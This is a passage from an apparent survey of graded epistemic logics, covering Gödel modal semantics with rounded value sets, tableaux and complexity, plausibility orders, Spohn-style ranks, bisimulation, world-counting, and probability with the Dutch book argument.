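The conditions on T_a(w) preserve laws of the original logic. If the set were {0, 1} and p had the value ½ throughout the cell, p and ~p would have the same value everywhere, but □_a p would round down to 0 and ~□_a p would be 1. In the standard models, □_a p is ½ in this situation and equals its own negation. Without closure under 1 − x, □p and ~◇~p can differ, although they should be equal. Bílková and colleagues show this in their work on uncertainty and confusion, using the set {0, ⅓, ½, 1} and a p with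 the value ⅓. Then □p is ⅓, but ~p is ⅔, so ◇~p rounds up to 1 and ~◇~p is 0. The third condition preserves introspection by giving □_a φ the same value throughout a cell.

A one-world model of this kind refutes △◇_a p → ◇_a △p if p has the value ¾ and T_a is {0, ½, 1}.

- The least member of T_a that is not below ¾ is 1, so ◇_a p is 1, and so is △◇_a p.
- Since p is not wholly true, △p is 0, and so is ◇_a △p.
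- The formula therefore has the value 1 → 0, which is 0.

Giving q the value ¼ at the same world refutes □_a ¬¬q → ¬¬□_a q, since ¬¬q is 1 but □_a q rounds down to 0.

### Should entire plausibility require a world where the statement is wholly true?

The failure of △◇_a p → ◇_a △p is open to question, but Bílková and colleagues defend it. They argue that an agent might find p entirely plausible because the values of p are large enough, even if none of them is 1. In their models, values between 1 and the next member of T_a below it count as large enough, and values between 0 and the next member above it count as negligibly small. Since T_a always contains ½, large enough values must be above ½ and negligible ones below it.

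Other logicians prefer witnessed models, in which some accessible world attains the value of each □ or ◇ formula. Ferrari and colleagues favour them because concrete worlds then justify every such formula, whereas in the standard models its value may depend on a limit that no world reaches. Their proof that □¬¬φ → ¬¬□φ holds in witnessed models shows the difference this makes. In the crisp case, if □φ has the value 0, some accessible world must give φ the value 0. Then ¬¬φ is 0 at that world, so □¬¬φ is 0 too. The same kind of reasoning establishes △◇_a p → ◇_a △p.

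Petr Hájek found two axioms, ◇(φ → □φ) and ◇(◇φ → φ), that express the requirement in the Gödel counterpart of S5. If some world in the cell makes φ as true as ◇φ, then ◇φ → φ has the value 1 there, so ◇(◇φ → φ) is also 1. But if the values of φ approach 0.8 without reaching it, ◇φ → φ has the same value as φ at every world, so ◇(◇φ → φ) is only 0.8. Witnessed models are also the usual choice in fuzzy description logics, which are formal languages for defining concepts and their relations.

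Every finite standard model is witnessed, because a finite set of values has a highest and a lowest member. But the one-world rounded model above refutes a formula that holds in every witnessed model, so the rounded models are not just witnessed models in another form.

That one-world model raises a problem for the defence in terms of "large enough". The agent considers only one world possible, so it has no uncertainty about p, which is true to degree ¾. Yet ◇_a p is 1 while □_a p is ½. If ¾ is large enough to make p entirely plausible, it is odd to round it down as well when we ask how far the agent knows p. The rounding makes more sense as shorthand, with the single world representing infinitely many worlds whose values come as close as we like to ½ and to 1.

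Paul's height seems a stronger reason to allow values that no world attains, since "under two metres" is an ordinary piece of information. A supporter of witnessed models can reply that nobody's information about height has such an exact cutoff, and that only finitely many heights remain if we count in whole millimetres. The weather case and the model for Alice and Brittney are finite, so the choice doesn't change their values, but it does affect which formulas count as general laws.

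### Testing a formula with a tableau

A tableau is a systematic attempt to build a countermodel. We assume the formula has a value below 1 at some world and work out what follows, replacing claims about long formulas with claims about their parts. When a claim can hold in several ways, the tableau splits into branches. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the formula is valid.

The claims in the tableaux of Bílková and colleagues are constraints such as w: φ ≥ d, which means that φ has at least the value d at w. The right-hand side is always 0, 1, an unknown such as d, a member t of a value set, or 1 minus one of these. Labels record which cell (or "cluster", in the terminology of Bílková and colleagues) a world belongs to for each agent, so the tableaux need not list every pair of worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. A new world goes into an existing cell of the agent whose knowledge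 is in question and into a new cell for every other agent.

The steps needed for the examples below are these:

- From w: ~φ ≥ x, infer w: φ ≤ 1 − x, and similarly for the other inequalities.
- From w: φ ∧ ψ ≥ x, infer the same lower bound for φ and for ψ.
- From w: φ → ψ < 1, infer w: φ ≥ d and w: ψ < d, where d is a new unknown.
- From w: □_a φ ≥ x, infer that □_a φ is either 1 or some smaller member t of the value set with t ≥ x. In the second case, add a world to the cell where φ is below the next member after t.
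- From w: □_a φ ≤ x, where x is below 1, infer that some member t of the value set is at most x, and add a world to the cell where φ is below the next member after t.
- From w: □_a φ = t, infer u: φ ≥ t for every world u in the cell.

A branch closes when no choice of numbers between 0 and 1 satisfies all its constraints and the conditions on the value sets. Since the constraints are linear inequalities, an algorithm can check this.

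The law that whatever an agent knows is true, □_a p → p, has a short closed tableau:

1. Assume w: □_a p → p < 1, with w in some cell of agent a.
2. By the step for implication, w: □_a p ≥ d and w: p < d.
3. The tableau splits. On the left branch, □_a p is 1. On the right branch, □_a p is some t with t ≥ d.
4. Since w is in its own cell, the left branch now contains w: p ≥ 1, and the right branch contains w: p ≥ t.
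5. The left branch closes because p cannot be at least 1 and also below d, which is at most 1. The right branch closes because p would have to be at least t, and so at least d, as well as below d.

The added world on the right branch plays no part in the contradiction. The formula is therefore valid.

The formula about Alice and Brittney, (□_a(~p → p) ∧ ◇_a p) → ◇_b p, leaves a branch open. If its value is below 1 at w0, then for some d, □_a(~p → p) and ◇_a p are both at least d and ◇_b p is below d. Written with □, the conditions on ◇_a p and ◇_b p become □_a ~p ≤ 1 − d and □_b ~p > 1 − d.

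The claim about □_a ~p adds a world w2 to Alice's cell, and the claim about □_b ~p adds a world w1 to Brittney's. On the branch that Bílková and colleagues develop, □_a(~p → p) is 1, so p must be at least ½ at both w0 and w2. We can meet this requirement at w2 by making p wholly true there. If every value set is {0, ½, 1}, □_b ~p has to be ½, and the constraints reduce to the following.

| World | Alice's cell | Brittney's cell | Constraint on p | Value chosen |
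|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | {w0, w2} | {w0, w1} | at least ½ and at most ½ | ½ |
| w1 | {w1} | {w0, w1} | above 0 and at most ½ | ½ |
| w2 | {w0, w2} | {w2} | equal to 1 | 1 |

Any d above ½ now satisfies the remaining constraints. The result is the earlier three-world model with value sets added, and the formula again has the value ½ at w0. A countermodel found this way need not be the smallest. If w1 were removed, Brittney's cell at w0 would contain only w0, ◇_b p would still be ½, and the formula would still fail.

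Every tableau terminates, because the steps break formulas into shorter ones and repeating a step within a cell adds nothing new. Any formula that is not valid in the rounded models therefore has a finite countermodel among them, which we can read off an open branch.

### Why rounding does not change the valid formulas

Bílková and colleagues prove that a formula is valid in the standard models exactly when it is valid in the rounded ones, so results about validity in the rounded models also hold for the standard ones.

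One direction is easy. Suppose φ fails in a standard model, which may be infinite. The new model has the same worlds, cells and valuation. For each agent and cell, let the value set consist of the values of that agent's □ formulas in φ, 1 minus each of these values, and the numbers 0, ½ and 1. This set is finite because φ has finitely many parts. It already contains every value needed for □, so rounding changes nothing and φ still fails.

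For the other direction, we have to turn a rounded countermodel into a standard one. In the one-world model with p at ¾, for example, we replace the world with infinitely many copies, all in one cell. In half of them, the value of p rises towards 1 (¾, ⅞, 11/12 and so on), and in the other half it falls towards ½ (¾, ⅝, 7/12 and so on). Under the standard clauses, ◇_a p is now 1 and □_a p is ½, which are the rounded values. △p is still 0 in every copy, so △◇_a p → ◇_a △p fails in this standard model too.

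In general, each copy comes from a rescaling that keeps every member of the value set fixed and squeezes the values between two neighbouring members towards one of them. The rescalings preserve order and respect 1 − x, so by the rescaling lemma in the previous section, comparisons within a copy have the same results as in the original. Respecting 1 − x means that if a rescaling pushes values above ½ upwards, it must push those below ½ downwards. This causes no conflict, because ½ is in the set, so no gap between neighbours extends across it. *Simplified Kripke semantics for K45-like Godel modal logics and its axiomatic extensions* already used infinitely many squeezed copies for the Gödel counterpart of K45.

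With several agents, the copies made for one agent's cell must also fit the other agents' cells. A world in Alice's cell may also belong to one of Brittney's cells that contains other worlds, and the values of p there affect what Alice knows about Brittney. Bílková and colleagues first arrange the countermodel as a tree of cells, in which any two different cells that each contain more than one world share at most one world, and no path leads back to its start. They can then work through the tree, copying each world along with everything below it.

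### How hard it is to test validity

For one agent, testing validity is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and it is coNP-complete if it is also as hard as any problem in coNP. Here the short proof is a countermodel, which needs only one cell and no more worlds than a fixed multiple of the formula's length.

For two or more agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, though it may take exponentially long. The difficulty comes from alternating between agents, as in "Ann knows that Ben knows that Ann knows". Each world in Ann's cell may lead to a new cell of Ben's, and each world there to another of Ann's, so the whole countermodel can become too large to store within that bound.

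The algorithm of Bílková and colleagues avoids storing it by following one chain of cells at a time. The algorithm marks a world as safe once it has found no contradiction in the cells beyond that world, then deletes those cells to reuse the memory. For a formula of length n, a chain has at most about n cells with about n worlds each. Each world needs memory roughly proportional to n, so the total grows as n³.

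Two-valued S5 has exactly the same complexity, and a translation shows why the graded logic cannot be easier. The translation replaces every basic statement p in a two-valued formula with △p. Since △p can only be 0 or 1, the new formula is valid in the graded logic exactly when the old one is valid in S5. A quick test for the graded logic would therefore give a quick test for S5. It is more surprising that the graded logic is no harder, since it allows infinitely many truth values. These results concern the worst case, so the two logics may still take different amounts of time on a particular formula.

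Witnessed models do not by themselves make the problem easy. *A Gödel Modal Logic over Witnessed Crisp Models* (Ferrari, Fiorentini and Rodriguez, 2025) proved that a witnessed logic with crisp accessibility has the finite model property and that an algorithm can test validity in it. The 2026 paper extends this to graded accessibility, finds that validity is PSPACE-complete, and provides a working program. That logic has only one □, but accessibility need not be an equivalence relation, so □□φ does not reduce to □φ as it does for one agent in S5. Ferrari and colleagues expect models without witnesses to be considerably more challenging for their method.

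### The missing axioms

A tableau can settle whether a given formula is valid, but it doesn't provide a list of basic laws from which all the valid formulas follow. For Gödel modal logics with ~, such a list was missing in October 2025 and still appears to be missing in December 2026.

Coniglio and colleagues report that there are axioms for Gödel logic with ~ but without modal operators. In 2021, Rodríguez and Vidal obtained axioms for crisp Gödel modal logic without ~ by adding □(φ ∨ ψ) → (□φ ∨ ◇ψ) to the axioms for graded accessibility. A proof that some set of axioms covers ~ and the modal operators together is still missing.

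The closest recent work, *Axiomatizing logics of finite Gödel-Kripke models* (Vidal and Rodriguez, 2026), studies completeness for Gödel modal logics with respect to finite models under the standard clauses. Axioms for finite models cannot simply be carried over to epistemic Gödel logic, because they must yield □¬¬q → ¬¬□q, which fails when cells can be infinite.

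## Plausibility orders and ranks on possible worlds

In epistemic Gödel logic, "It is hailing" is either completely implausible or completely plausible for Ann, because in each world it is either wholly true or wholly false. In plausibility models, every statement is either true or false in a world, and each agent grades the worlds instead, so Ann can consider hail possible and still find it less plausible than rain. Some of these models only order the worlds, while others give each world a number called its rank.

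### Belief as truth in the most plausible worlds

Ordered models came into epistemic logic from the theory of belief revision, which studies how agents should change their beliefs when new information conflicts with them. In the 2000s Oliver Board, Johan van Benthem, Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and others developed versions for several agents. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, define an epistemic plausibility model as a model with worlds, cells and a valuation, plus a plausibility order for each agent. We can write w ≤_a v for "agent a finds w at least as plausible as v", though papers differ over which way round the sign goes. The order has to meet three conditions:

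- agent a compares two worlds only if they belong to the same cell of a;
- ≤_a is reflexive and transitive;
- every non-empty set of worlds within a cell has a most plausible member, meaning one that is at least as plausible as all the others.

The last condition also applies to sets of two worlds, so any two worlds in a cell are comparable, although they may tie. We can recover the cells from the order, since two worlds share a cell exactly when the agent compares them. Many papers therefore leave the cells out of the definition.

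Agent a still knows φ at a world w if φ is true in every world of a's cell at w. The formula B_a φ, "a believes φ", is true at w if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds of that cell.

Suppose Ann finds the dry world most plausible, then the rain world, then the hail world. Her cell contains all three, so her beliefs depend only on the dry world. She believes that it is dry, although it is raining. At the dry world Ben's cell is {dry}, so he knows there that it is dry. Ann therefore believes that Ben knows that it is dry, and B_Ann □_Ben dry is true at the rain world. In fact Ben knows that it is not dry. If he finds rain more plausible than hail, he also correctly believes that it is raining, but he does not know it.

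Plausibility models combine S5 knowledge with ordinary belief, which has the awkward consequence that Ann cannot mistakenly believe she knows something.

The definition also gives an agent the same order at every world of a cell, so agents always know what they believe. In *A Combined System for Update Logic and Belief Revision*, Aucher (2003) answers the objection that the order should depend on which world is actual by arguing that an agent has the same information throughout a cell and so the same basis for grading its worlds. This argument is convincing if agents are fully aware of their own grading, but van Benthem and Smets call the assumption debatable. Demey (2011), in *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models*, starts from models in which the order can vary from world to world.

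We could also drop the requirement that all worlds in a cell be comparable. The model could then include someone who has no view on whether hail is more plausible than a post office strike, which epistemic Gödel logic does not allow. But we would lose rational monotonicity, the principle that if an agent believes φ and does not believe that ψ is false, then the agent also believes φ on the supposition that ψ.

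To see how it fails, suppose Ann's cell contains a dry world, a hail world and a world with a strike and no hail. She finds the dry world more plausible than the hail world and cannot compare the strike world with either. We now count a world as most plausible if no other world is more plausible than it. Ann believes that it is not hailing, because the dry world is more plausible than the hail world, and she does not rule out a strike. But if she supposes that there is hail or a strike, no remaining world is more plausible than the hail world, so on that supposition she no longer believes that it is not hailing. This is not obviously a fault, since it seems reasonable for Ann to suspend judgement if she has no view about how plausible hail is compared with a strike.

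### Conditional belief and safe belief

Plain belief depends only on the top level of the order. Imagine a second Ann whose order is dry, hail, rain. Both Anns believe that it is dry, and they know equally little about the weather. To tell them apart, we need to ask what each believes on the supposition that it is not dry.

Conditional belief does this. B_a(φ | ψ), "a believes φ on condition ψ", is true at w if φ is true in all the most plausible ψ-worlds of a's cell, where a ψ-world is a world in which ψ is true. The first Ann believes that it is raining on condition that it is raining or hailing, and the second Ann does not. In general, if a considers at least one of φ and ψ possible, then

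B_a(¬ψ | φ ∨ ψ)

is true exactly when the most plausible φ-world in the cell is strictly more plausible than every ψ-world. In other words, a finds φ strictly more plausible than ψ. This is the comparison that no formula about Ann's knowledge alone could express.

Believing φ on condition ψ is different from believing ψ → φ. Ann believes that it is dry, so she also believes ¬dry → hail, which is true in the dry world because its first part is false there. But on condition that it is not dry, she believes that it is raining.

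Plain belief is conditional belief with a condition that is always true. Knowledge is also a special case of conditional belief. If the cell contains no ψ-world, B_a(φ | ψ) is true for every φ, including contradictions. So a knows φ exactly when a believes a contradiction on condition ¬φ.

The condition can be about another agent. Conditional on Ben not knowing that it is dry, Ann believes it is raining, because rain is the more plausible of the two worlds that meet the condition, rain and hail. On the same condition, she believes Ben knows that it is not dry. Her conditional beliefs about Ben are therefore accurate, although her plain belief about him is false. For statements about facts such as the weather, an agent's conditional beliefs are also what the agent would believe after learning that the condition is true.

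Learning something true can lead an agent to replace a true belief with a false one. Suppose it is hailing. Ann correctly believes that it is not raining, but only because she thinks it is dry. If someone truthfully tells her that it is not dry, she concludes that it is raining. Van Benthem and Smets describe such cases as misleading with the truth.

A safe belief is one that no true information of this sort can overturn. The formula S_a φ, read "a safely believes φ", is true at w if φ is true in every world of the cell that is at least as plausible as w. If rain is again the actual world, the worlds to check are dry and rain. It is not hailing in either, so Ann safely believes that it is not hailing. She doesn't know this, because the hail world is in her cell. Her belief that it is dry is not safe, because it is false in the actual world.

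Everything an agent knows is a safe belief, and every safe belief is a true belief. But agents cannot always tell which of their beliefs are safe. For example, at the hail world, Ann does not safely believe that it is not hailing, because this is false there. She also does not safely believe that she lacks this safe belief, because she has it at the rain world, which she finds more plausible.

None of this needs numbers, and numbers can suggest opinions that Ann doesn't have. If we give the dry, rain and hail worlds the ranks 0, 1 and 3, the step from rain to hail looks twice as large as the step from dry to rain. Ann may think only that hail would surprise her more than rain, without being able to say how much more, so different modellers could pick different numbers without any of them being wrong about her. An order avoids this problem because it records only which worlds she finds more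 plausible than others, not by how much.

### Ranks

Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranks in 1988 for the beliefs of a single agent. He called the functions that assign ranks to possible worlds ordinal conditional functions, and most people now call them ranking functions. Aucher applied them to several agents, and so did Hans van Ditmarsch in a system published in 2005.

A ranking function κ gives each world a rank, and at least one world has to have rank 0. The lower the rank, the more plausible the world. Spohn allowed ordinals, which continue beyond the natural numbers, but the natural numbers are enough here. The rest of the theory follows from two definitions:

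- the rank of a set of worlds A, written κ(A), is the lowest rank of any world in A, and the empty set has rank infinity;
- the conditional rank of a world w in A, given A, is κ(w | A) = κ(w) − κ(A).

The rank of a statement is the rank of the set of worlds in which it is true. Since some world has rank 0, a statement or its negation, or both, must have rank 0. The rank of "φ or ψ" is the lower of the ranks of φ and ψ, so a disjunction is no more plausible than its more plausible part.

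Lower ranks mean greater plausibility, the reverse of the values in epistemic Gödel logic, but the extremes of the two scales correspond. A statement has rank 0 if it is entirely plausible for the agent, and rank infinity within the agent's cell if the agent knows it to be false. As in Gödel logic, a statement and its negation can both be entirely plausible, so an agent need not believe a statement of rank 0. An agent believes φ if ¬φ has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief.

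In Aucher's models, each agent has a separate ranking function and a separate set of cells. The language has an operator for each degree of belief. The formula B_a^n φ, read "a believes φ to degree n", is true at a world w exactly when φ is true in every world of a's cell at w that has rank n or lower. Equivalently, every ¬φ-world in the cell has a rank greater than n. Belief to a higher degree is harder to have because φ must be true in more worlds. Aucher also sets a highest rank M, on the grounds that beyond some point agents no longer distinguish between implausible worlds. Belief to degree M is then the same as knowledge.

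Let Ann's ranks be 0 for dry, 1 for rain and 3 for hail.

| Statement | Rank for Ann | Rank of its negation | Degrees to which Ann believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is dry | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is raining | 1 | 0 | none |
| It is not hailing | 0 | 3 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| Ben knows that it is dry | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben knows whether it is dry | 0 | infinity | all |

Ann believes to degree 0 that it is dry, because it is dry in the only world with rank 0. She does not believe this to degree 1, since that would require it to be dry in the rain world too. She believes to degree 2, but not to degree 3, that it is not hailing. Her beliefs to degree 1 and to degree 2 are the same because no world has rank 2. Her mistaken belief about Ben is as firm as her mistaken belief about the weather, because the rain world is the lowest-ranked world in which each is false.

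Suppose Ben began with the same ranks as Ann and then heard something falling on the roof, which ruled out the dry world. The set {rain, hail} has rank 1, the lower of 1 and 3. His conditional ranks are therefore 1 − 1 = 0 for rain and 3 − 1 = 2 for hail. He believes to degree 1 that it is raining, but not to degree 2, because the hail world has conditional rank 2. At the dry world, his cell contains only that world, and its conditional rank is 0.

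The subtraction gives each cell a world of conditional rank 0, which keeps agents from believing every statement to degree 0. Aucher does not require the original ranks to include a 0 in every cell, since a cell may lose all its worlds of rank 0 when agents learn something. If Ben kept the ranks 1 and 3, his cell would have no world of rank 0. Every statement is vacuously true in all worlds of rank 0 when there are none, so by the clause for B_a^n he would believe every statement to degree 0, including that it is both raining and dry.

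Nested statements work as they do for knowledge. "Ben believes to degree 1 that it is raining" is true at the rain and hail worlds and false at the dry world. Ann therefore believes to degree 0 that the statement is false. Conditional on the weather not being dry, she believes that the statement is true.

### What the distances are for

Conditional and safe belief depend only on the order of the worlds, so replacing Ann's ranks 0, 1 and 3 with 0, 1 and 2 would not change either. The distances between ranks can matter for other purposes, mainly for determining what happens when an agent changes beliefs more than once.

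In Spohn's theory, an agent accepts new information with a given firmness. Suppose Ann ranks the dry world at 0, rain at 1 and hail at 3, and someone not wholly reliable tells her that it is not dry. If she accepts this with firmness 1, the rain and hail worlds move down together until the lower of them has rank 0, and the dry world moves to rank 1. Rain is then at 0, dry at 1 and hail at 2. If hail had started at 2, it would have ended at 1, level with dry. Two agents with the same order can therefore accept the same report equally firmly and end with different orders, so their next change of mind may lead them to different beliefs.

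An order can be revised by rules that don't use distances, but each rule has to stipulate where the demoted worlds go, and it gives the same result for every agent with the same order. With ranks, the result depends on how implausible the agent initially found each world.

This still leaves the objection that the numbers are more precise than agents' judgments of plausibility. In 2008 Matthias Hild and Spohn answered it by showing how to measure ranks from the way an agent gives up beliefs. In Spohn's theory, an agent gives up a belief in A by lowering the ranks of all worlds outside A by the same amount, so that the most plausible of them has rank 0. The ranks of the worlds in A stay the same. To measure the ranks, an observer needs to know only which beliefs remain afterwards.

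The method compares distances. Suppose the weather case also has a snow world and two new agents, Cara and Dan. Both rank the worlds in the order dry, rain, snow, hail, but with different numbers. Each first gives up the belief that it is neither raining nor hailing, and then the belief that it is neither snowing nor hailing.

| Agent and stage | Dry | Rain | Snow | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara, at the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
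| Cara, after giving up "neither rain nor hail" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cara, after giving up "neither snow nor hail" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan, at the start | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Dan, after giving up "neither rain nor hail" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Dan, after giving up "neither snow nor hail" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the end Cara still believes that it is not hailing, and Dan still believes that it is not snowing. When they give up "neither rain nor hail", the rank of hail becomes its distance from rain. For Cara this distance is 3, which is more than the rank of snow, so snow becomes believable first. For Dan it is 2, which is less than the rank of snow, so hail does. The surviving belief therefore shows whether the step from rain to hail is larger or smaller than the step from dry to snow.

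Hild and Spohn showed that, with enough comparisons like this, an agent's pattern of giving up beliefs fixes the ranks except for the choice of unit. Doubling every rank changes nothing we could observe. Ratios of ranks are still meaningful, so we can say that hail is three times as implausible for Ann as rain, a claim that has no meaning in epistemic Gödel logic.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, since it ties the numbers to something an agent does, but it answers the charge of false precision less well. The measurement works only for agents who give up beliefs in the regular way the theory requires, over a long series of hypothetical cases, and people's dispositions are probably not that orderly. If Ann has no settled response to such a series, she has no precise ranks to measure.

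The degree operators also depend on the unit of rank. "Believes to degree 1", like "is longer than 1", means something only once we have chosen a unit. With ranks 0, 1 and 3, Ann does not believe to degree 1 that it is dry. If we double the ranks to 0, 2 and 6, she does, although her pattern of giving up beliefs is the same.

### When different orders satisfy the same formulas

Even an order without numbers may contain more detail than the agent's beliefs require. Suppose Ann is the only agent, the weather can only be dry or rainy, and she ranks three worlds, from most to least plausible: a dry world, a rain world and a second dry world. The second dry world makes no difference to what she knows or believes, even conditionally. Any condition true in it is also true in the first dry world, which is more plausible, so the second is never among the most plausible worlds that meet a condition.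 We could delete it or move it to the top, and the same formulas would remain true. Andersen, Bolander and colleagues generalise this example in *Bisimulation for single-agent plausibility models*. For one agent, worlds with the same basic facts satisfy the same formulas, and only the most plausible of them affects what the agent knows or believes.

With several agents, two worlds can have the same weather and still differ in what someone knows. In the first dry world, Ben hears no rain on the roof, so he knows that it is dry. In the second, he is wearing headphones and cannot tell whether it is dry or raining. If Ann conditions on its being dry and Ben not knowing this, the second world is the one she considers, so deleting it would change her conditional beliefs.

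Before deciding which worlds are redundant for Ann, we have to know which worlds are alike for Ben. But Ben's beliefs may be about Ann, so which worlds are alike for him depends in turn on which are alike for her. In their work on a single agent, Andersen and colleagues could not find a satisfactory way to avoid this circularity. Matching worlds by their basic facts was too crude, and a stricter test still failed to match some worlds that satisfy the same formulas. They considered it self-defeating to define likeness by the matching itself.

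Their later paper on several agents makes this circular approach work. Andersen and colleagues start with a proposed matching between worlds and test it in two steps:

1. In each agent's cells, they move every world to the level of the most plausible world in the cell that is matched with it.
2. They check that matched worlds agree on the basic statements and that, in the adjusted orders, every step from one of them to a more plausible or less plausible world has a counterpart from the other.

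A matching that passes this test is a bisimulation for plausibility models. When every cell is finite, two worlds satisfy the same formulas about knowledge and conditional belief exactly when a bisimulation links them. We can therefore rearrange an order without changing which of these formulas hold, as long as we keep the order between the most plausible worlds of each matched group. *Bisimulation for conditional modalities* (2018) proves a similar correspondence for a wider class of conditional operators, including conditional belief in models where beliefs rest on pieces of evidence.

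The adjustment also affects safe belief. In the example with Ann alone, one dry world is more plausible than the rain world and the other is less plausible. If the less plausible dry world is the actual one, her belief that it is dry is not safe by the standard definition, because the rain world is more plausible than the actual world. The adjustment moves the actual world to the top of the order, which makes the belief safe.

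The right answer depends on what Ann could learn. If she could learn only that she is not in the first dry world, she would come to believe that it is raining. But no formula is true in one dry world and false in the other, so she could not learn this from any statement in the language. Andersen and colleagues therefore adjust the order before defining safe belief. Demey keeps the original order, and nested formulas about safe belief can then express how often dry and rain worlds alternate in a long chain. This makes the language much more expressive, but it also allows infinitely many different single-agent models, even with only one basic statement. With adjusted orders and finitely many basic statements, there are only finitely many different single-agent models, which is useful for programs that search for a plan of action.

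### Degrees that count levels

Andersen and colleagues also define degrees of belief, but they count the levels of the adjusted order instead of using Spohn's ranks. Agent a believes φ to degree n if φ is true throughout the n + 1 most plausible levels of the cell. Because no level can be empty, Ann's ranks of 0, 1 and 3 become levels 0, 1 and 2, and she believes to degree 1 instead of 2 that it is not hailing.

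Without the adjustment, if we inserted an exact copy of the rain world between rain and hail, hail would drop to level 3 and Ann's belief that it is not hailing would become firmer for no reason. The adjustment prevents this by moving the copy up to the same level as the original.

The theorem about matchings also holds for these degrees of belief and for the adjusted notion of safe belief. If a formula in one of the three languages distinguishes two finite models, each of the other two languages also has a formula that distinguishes them. The languages are still not equally expressive, because when one formula distinguishes many pairs of models, another language may have no single formula that distinguishes them all. Andersen and colleagues once said they were confident of proving that the languages were equally expressive, but they later disproved it.

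Formulas about degrees cannot express conditional belief, because conditional belief can depend on any level of the plausibility order, whereas each formula mentions only finitely many degrees. For any such formula, let k be the highest degree it mentions. We can build two models in which the k + 1 most plausible levels contain only worlds without hail, and the next two levels contain one hail world with wind and one without. The models differ only in which hail world is more plausible. The formula has the same truth value in both models, but "on condition that it is hailing, Ann believes that it is windy" is true in only one, so the formula cannot express it.

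In the other direction, conditional belief cannot express belief to degree 1. Suppose Ann's order is dry, then rain. She believes only to degree 0 that it is dry, because level 1 contains the rain world. Now split the dry world in two according to whether a coin in another room shows heads or tails, and suppose Ann finds heads more plausible, so that her order becomes dry with heads, dry with tails, rain. She now believes to degree 1 that it is dry, yet every formula about conditional belief that does not mention the coin keeps its truth value. The same argument works against any formula proposed to express belief to degree 1, because the formula leaves out some basic statement that can be used in place of the one about the coin.

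Safe belief is strictly more expressive than conditional belief, since B_a(φ | ψ) is equivalent to

◇_a ψ → ◇_a(ψ ∧ S_a(ψ → φ)).

If a considers ψ possible, this formula requires some ψ-world such that φ is true in every ψ-world at least as plausible as that one. Safe belief cannot express degrees, for the same reason that conditional belief cannot.

The coin also shows a weakness in counting levels. A hunch about a coin should not make Ann more confident that it is dry, but the number of levels measures how many distinctions she draws above the rain world, not how implausible she finds rain. Ranks avoid this problem if we allow more than one step between worlds from the start. If rain has rank 4, we can give heads rank 0 and tails rank 1 without changing rain's rank. Measuring strength of belief therefore seems to require distances, although an order is enough for conditional belief.

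### Counting accessible worlds

Another family of logics attaches natural numbers to belief but uses them to count worlds. In the basic form, ⟨a⟩_n φ is true if φ is true in at least n of the worlds accessible to agent a. Wiebe van der Hoek and John-Jules Meyer used such operators in 1992 to express how confident an agent is, and *Dynamic Graded Epistemic Logic* (Ma and van Ditmarsch, 2019) gives a version for several agents.

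The motivating example for counting worlds is an agent who receives information from three sources, each of which corresponds to a world. All three sources support p, two support q and one supports ¬q. The grade of a statement is the number of worlds in which it is true, so p has grade 3, q has grade 2 and ¬q has grade 1. The agent is therefore more confident of q than of ¬q. More generally, each accessible world can have a weight, and the grade of a statement is the total weight of the accessible worlds in which it is true, so a world with weight 3 counts as much as three copies with weight 1.

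In these logics, copying a world can therefore change what an agent believes, which never happens in a plausibility model. Ma and van Ditmarsch therefore use a different kind of bisimulation, which compares the weights of whole sets of worlds. Counting worlds makes sense if each one stands for a separate source, but it is misleading if the sources are not independent, as when three weather forecasts all rely on the same satellite image.

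The grades of incompatible statements add up. If Ann has two forecasts for rain and one for hail, then rain has grade 2, hail has grade 1, and "rain or hail" has grade 3. With ranks, "rain or hail" is only as plausible as rain, and adding less plausible kinds of weather does not change this.

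## Probability and general plausibility measures

Probabilities add up in the same way as those grades. If Ann gives rain a probability of 0.25 and hail a probability of 0.05, she must give "rain or hail" 0.30, because the two cannot occur together. A probability measure gives every set of worlds a number that is at least 0, and it gives the set of all worlds 1. If two sets have no world in common, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities.

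### One number for belief, evidence, betting and decisions

The best argument for probability is that a single number can measure the strength of a belief, change with evidence by a fixed rule, and guide decisions. Ann believes to degree 0.05 that it is hailing. If she learns B, her probability for A becomes P(A ∩ B) / P(B). She can also use her probability for hail to decide whether to spend $1 on covering her seedlings, when hail would otherwise destroy $10 worth of them. At 0.05, the expected loss from leaving them uncovered is 50 cents, so she should not cover them. At 0.20 it is $2, so she should. A plausibility order is not enough to make this decision, because dry weather ranks above rain, and rain above hail, whether their probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 or 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20.

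The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes one way to use betting to measure an agent's probability for a statement. The probability is the highest price the agent would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. According to the Dutch book argument, which builds on this measure, an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is exposed to a guaranteed loss.

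Suppose Ann's degrees are 0.25 for rain and 0.05 for hail but, as with ranks, she considers "rain or hail" only as plausible as rain, at 0.25. If she treats these degrees as fair prices for $1 bets, she will buy a bet on rain for 25 cents and a bet on hail for 5 cents, and sell a bet on "rain or hail" for 25 cents. She has paid 30 cents and received 25, so she loses 5 cents whatever the weather. If it is dry, no bet pays out, and if it is raining or hailing, she wins $1 on one of the bets she bought and owes $1 on the bet she sold.

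The argument depends on a loose link between degrees and prices. A cautious person may refuse a large bet at odds she would accept for $5. Philippe Smets and Robert Kennes's transferable belief model deliberately separates degrees from prices. Its agents hold degrees of belief that need not obey the rules of probability, and convert them into probabilities only when they have to bet. So the argument is strong for degrees that guide bets directly, but weak for degrees that only record how plausible Ann finds something.

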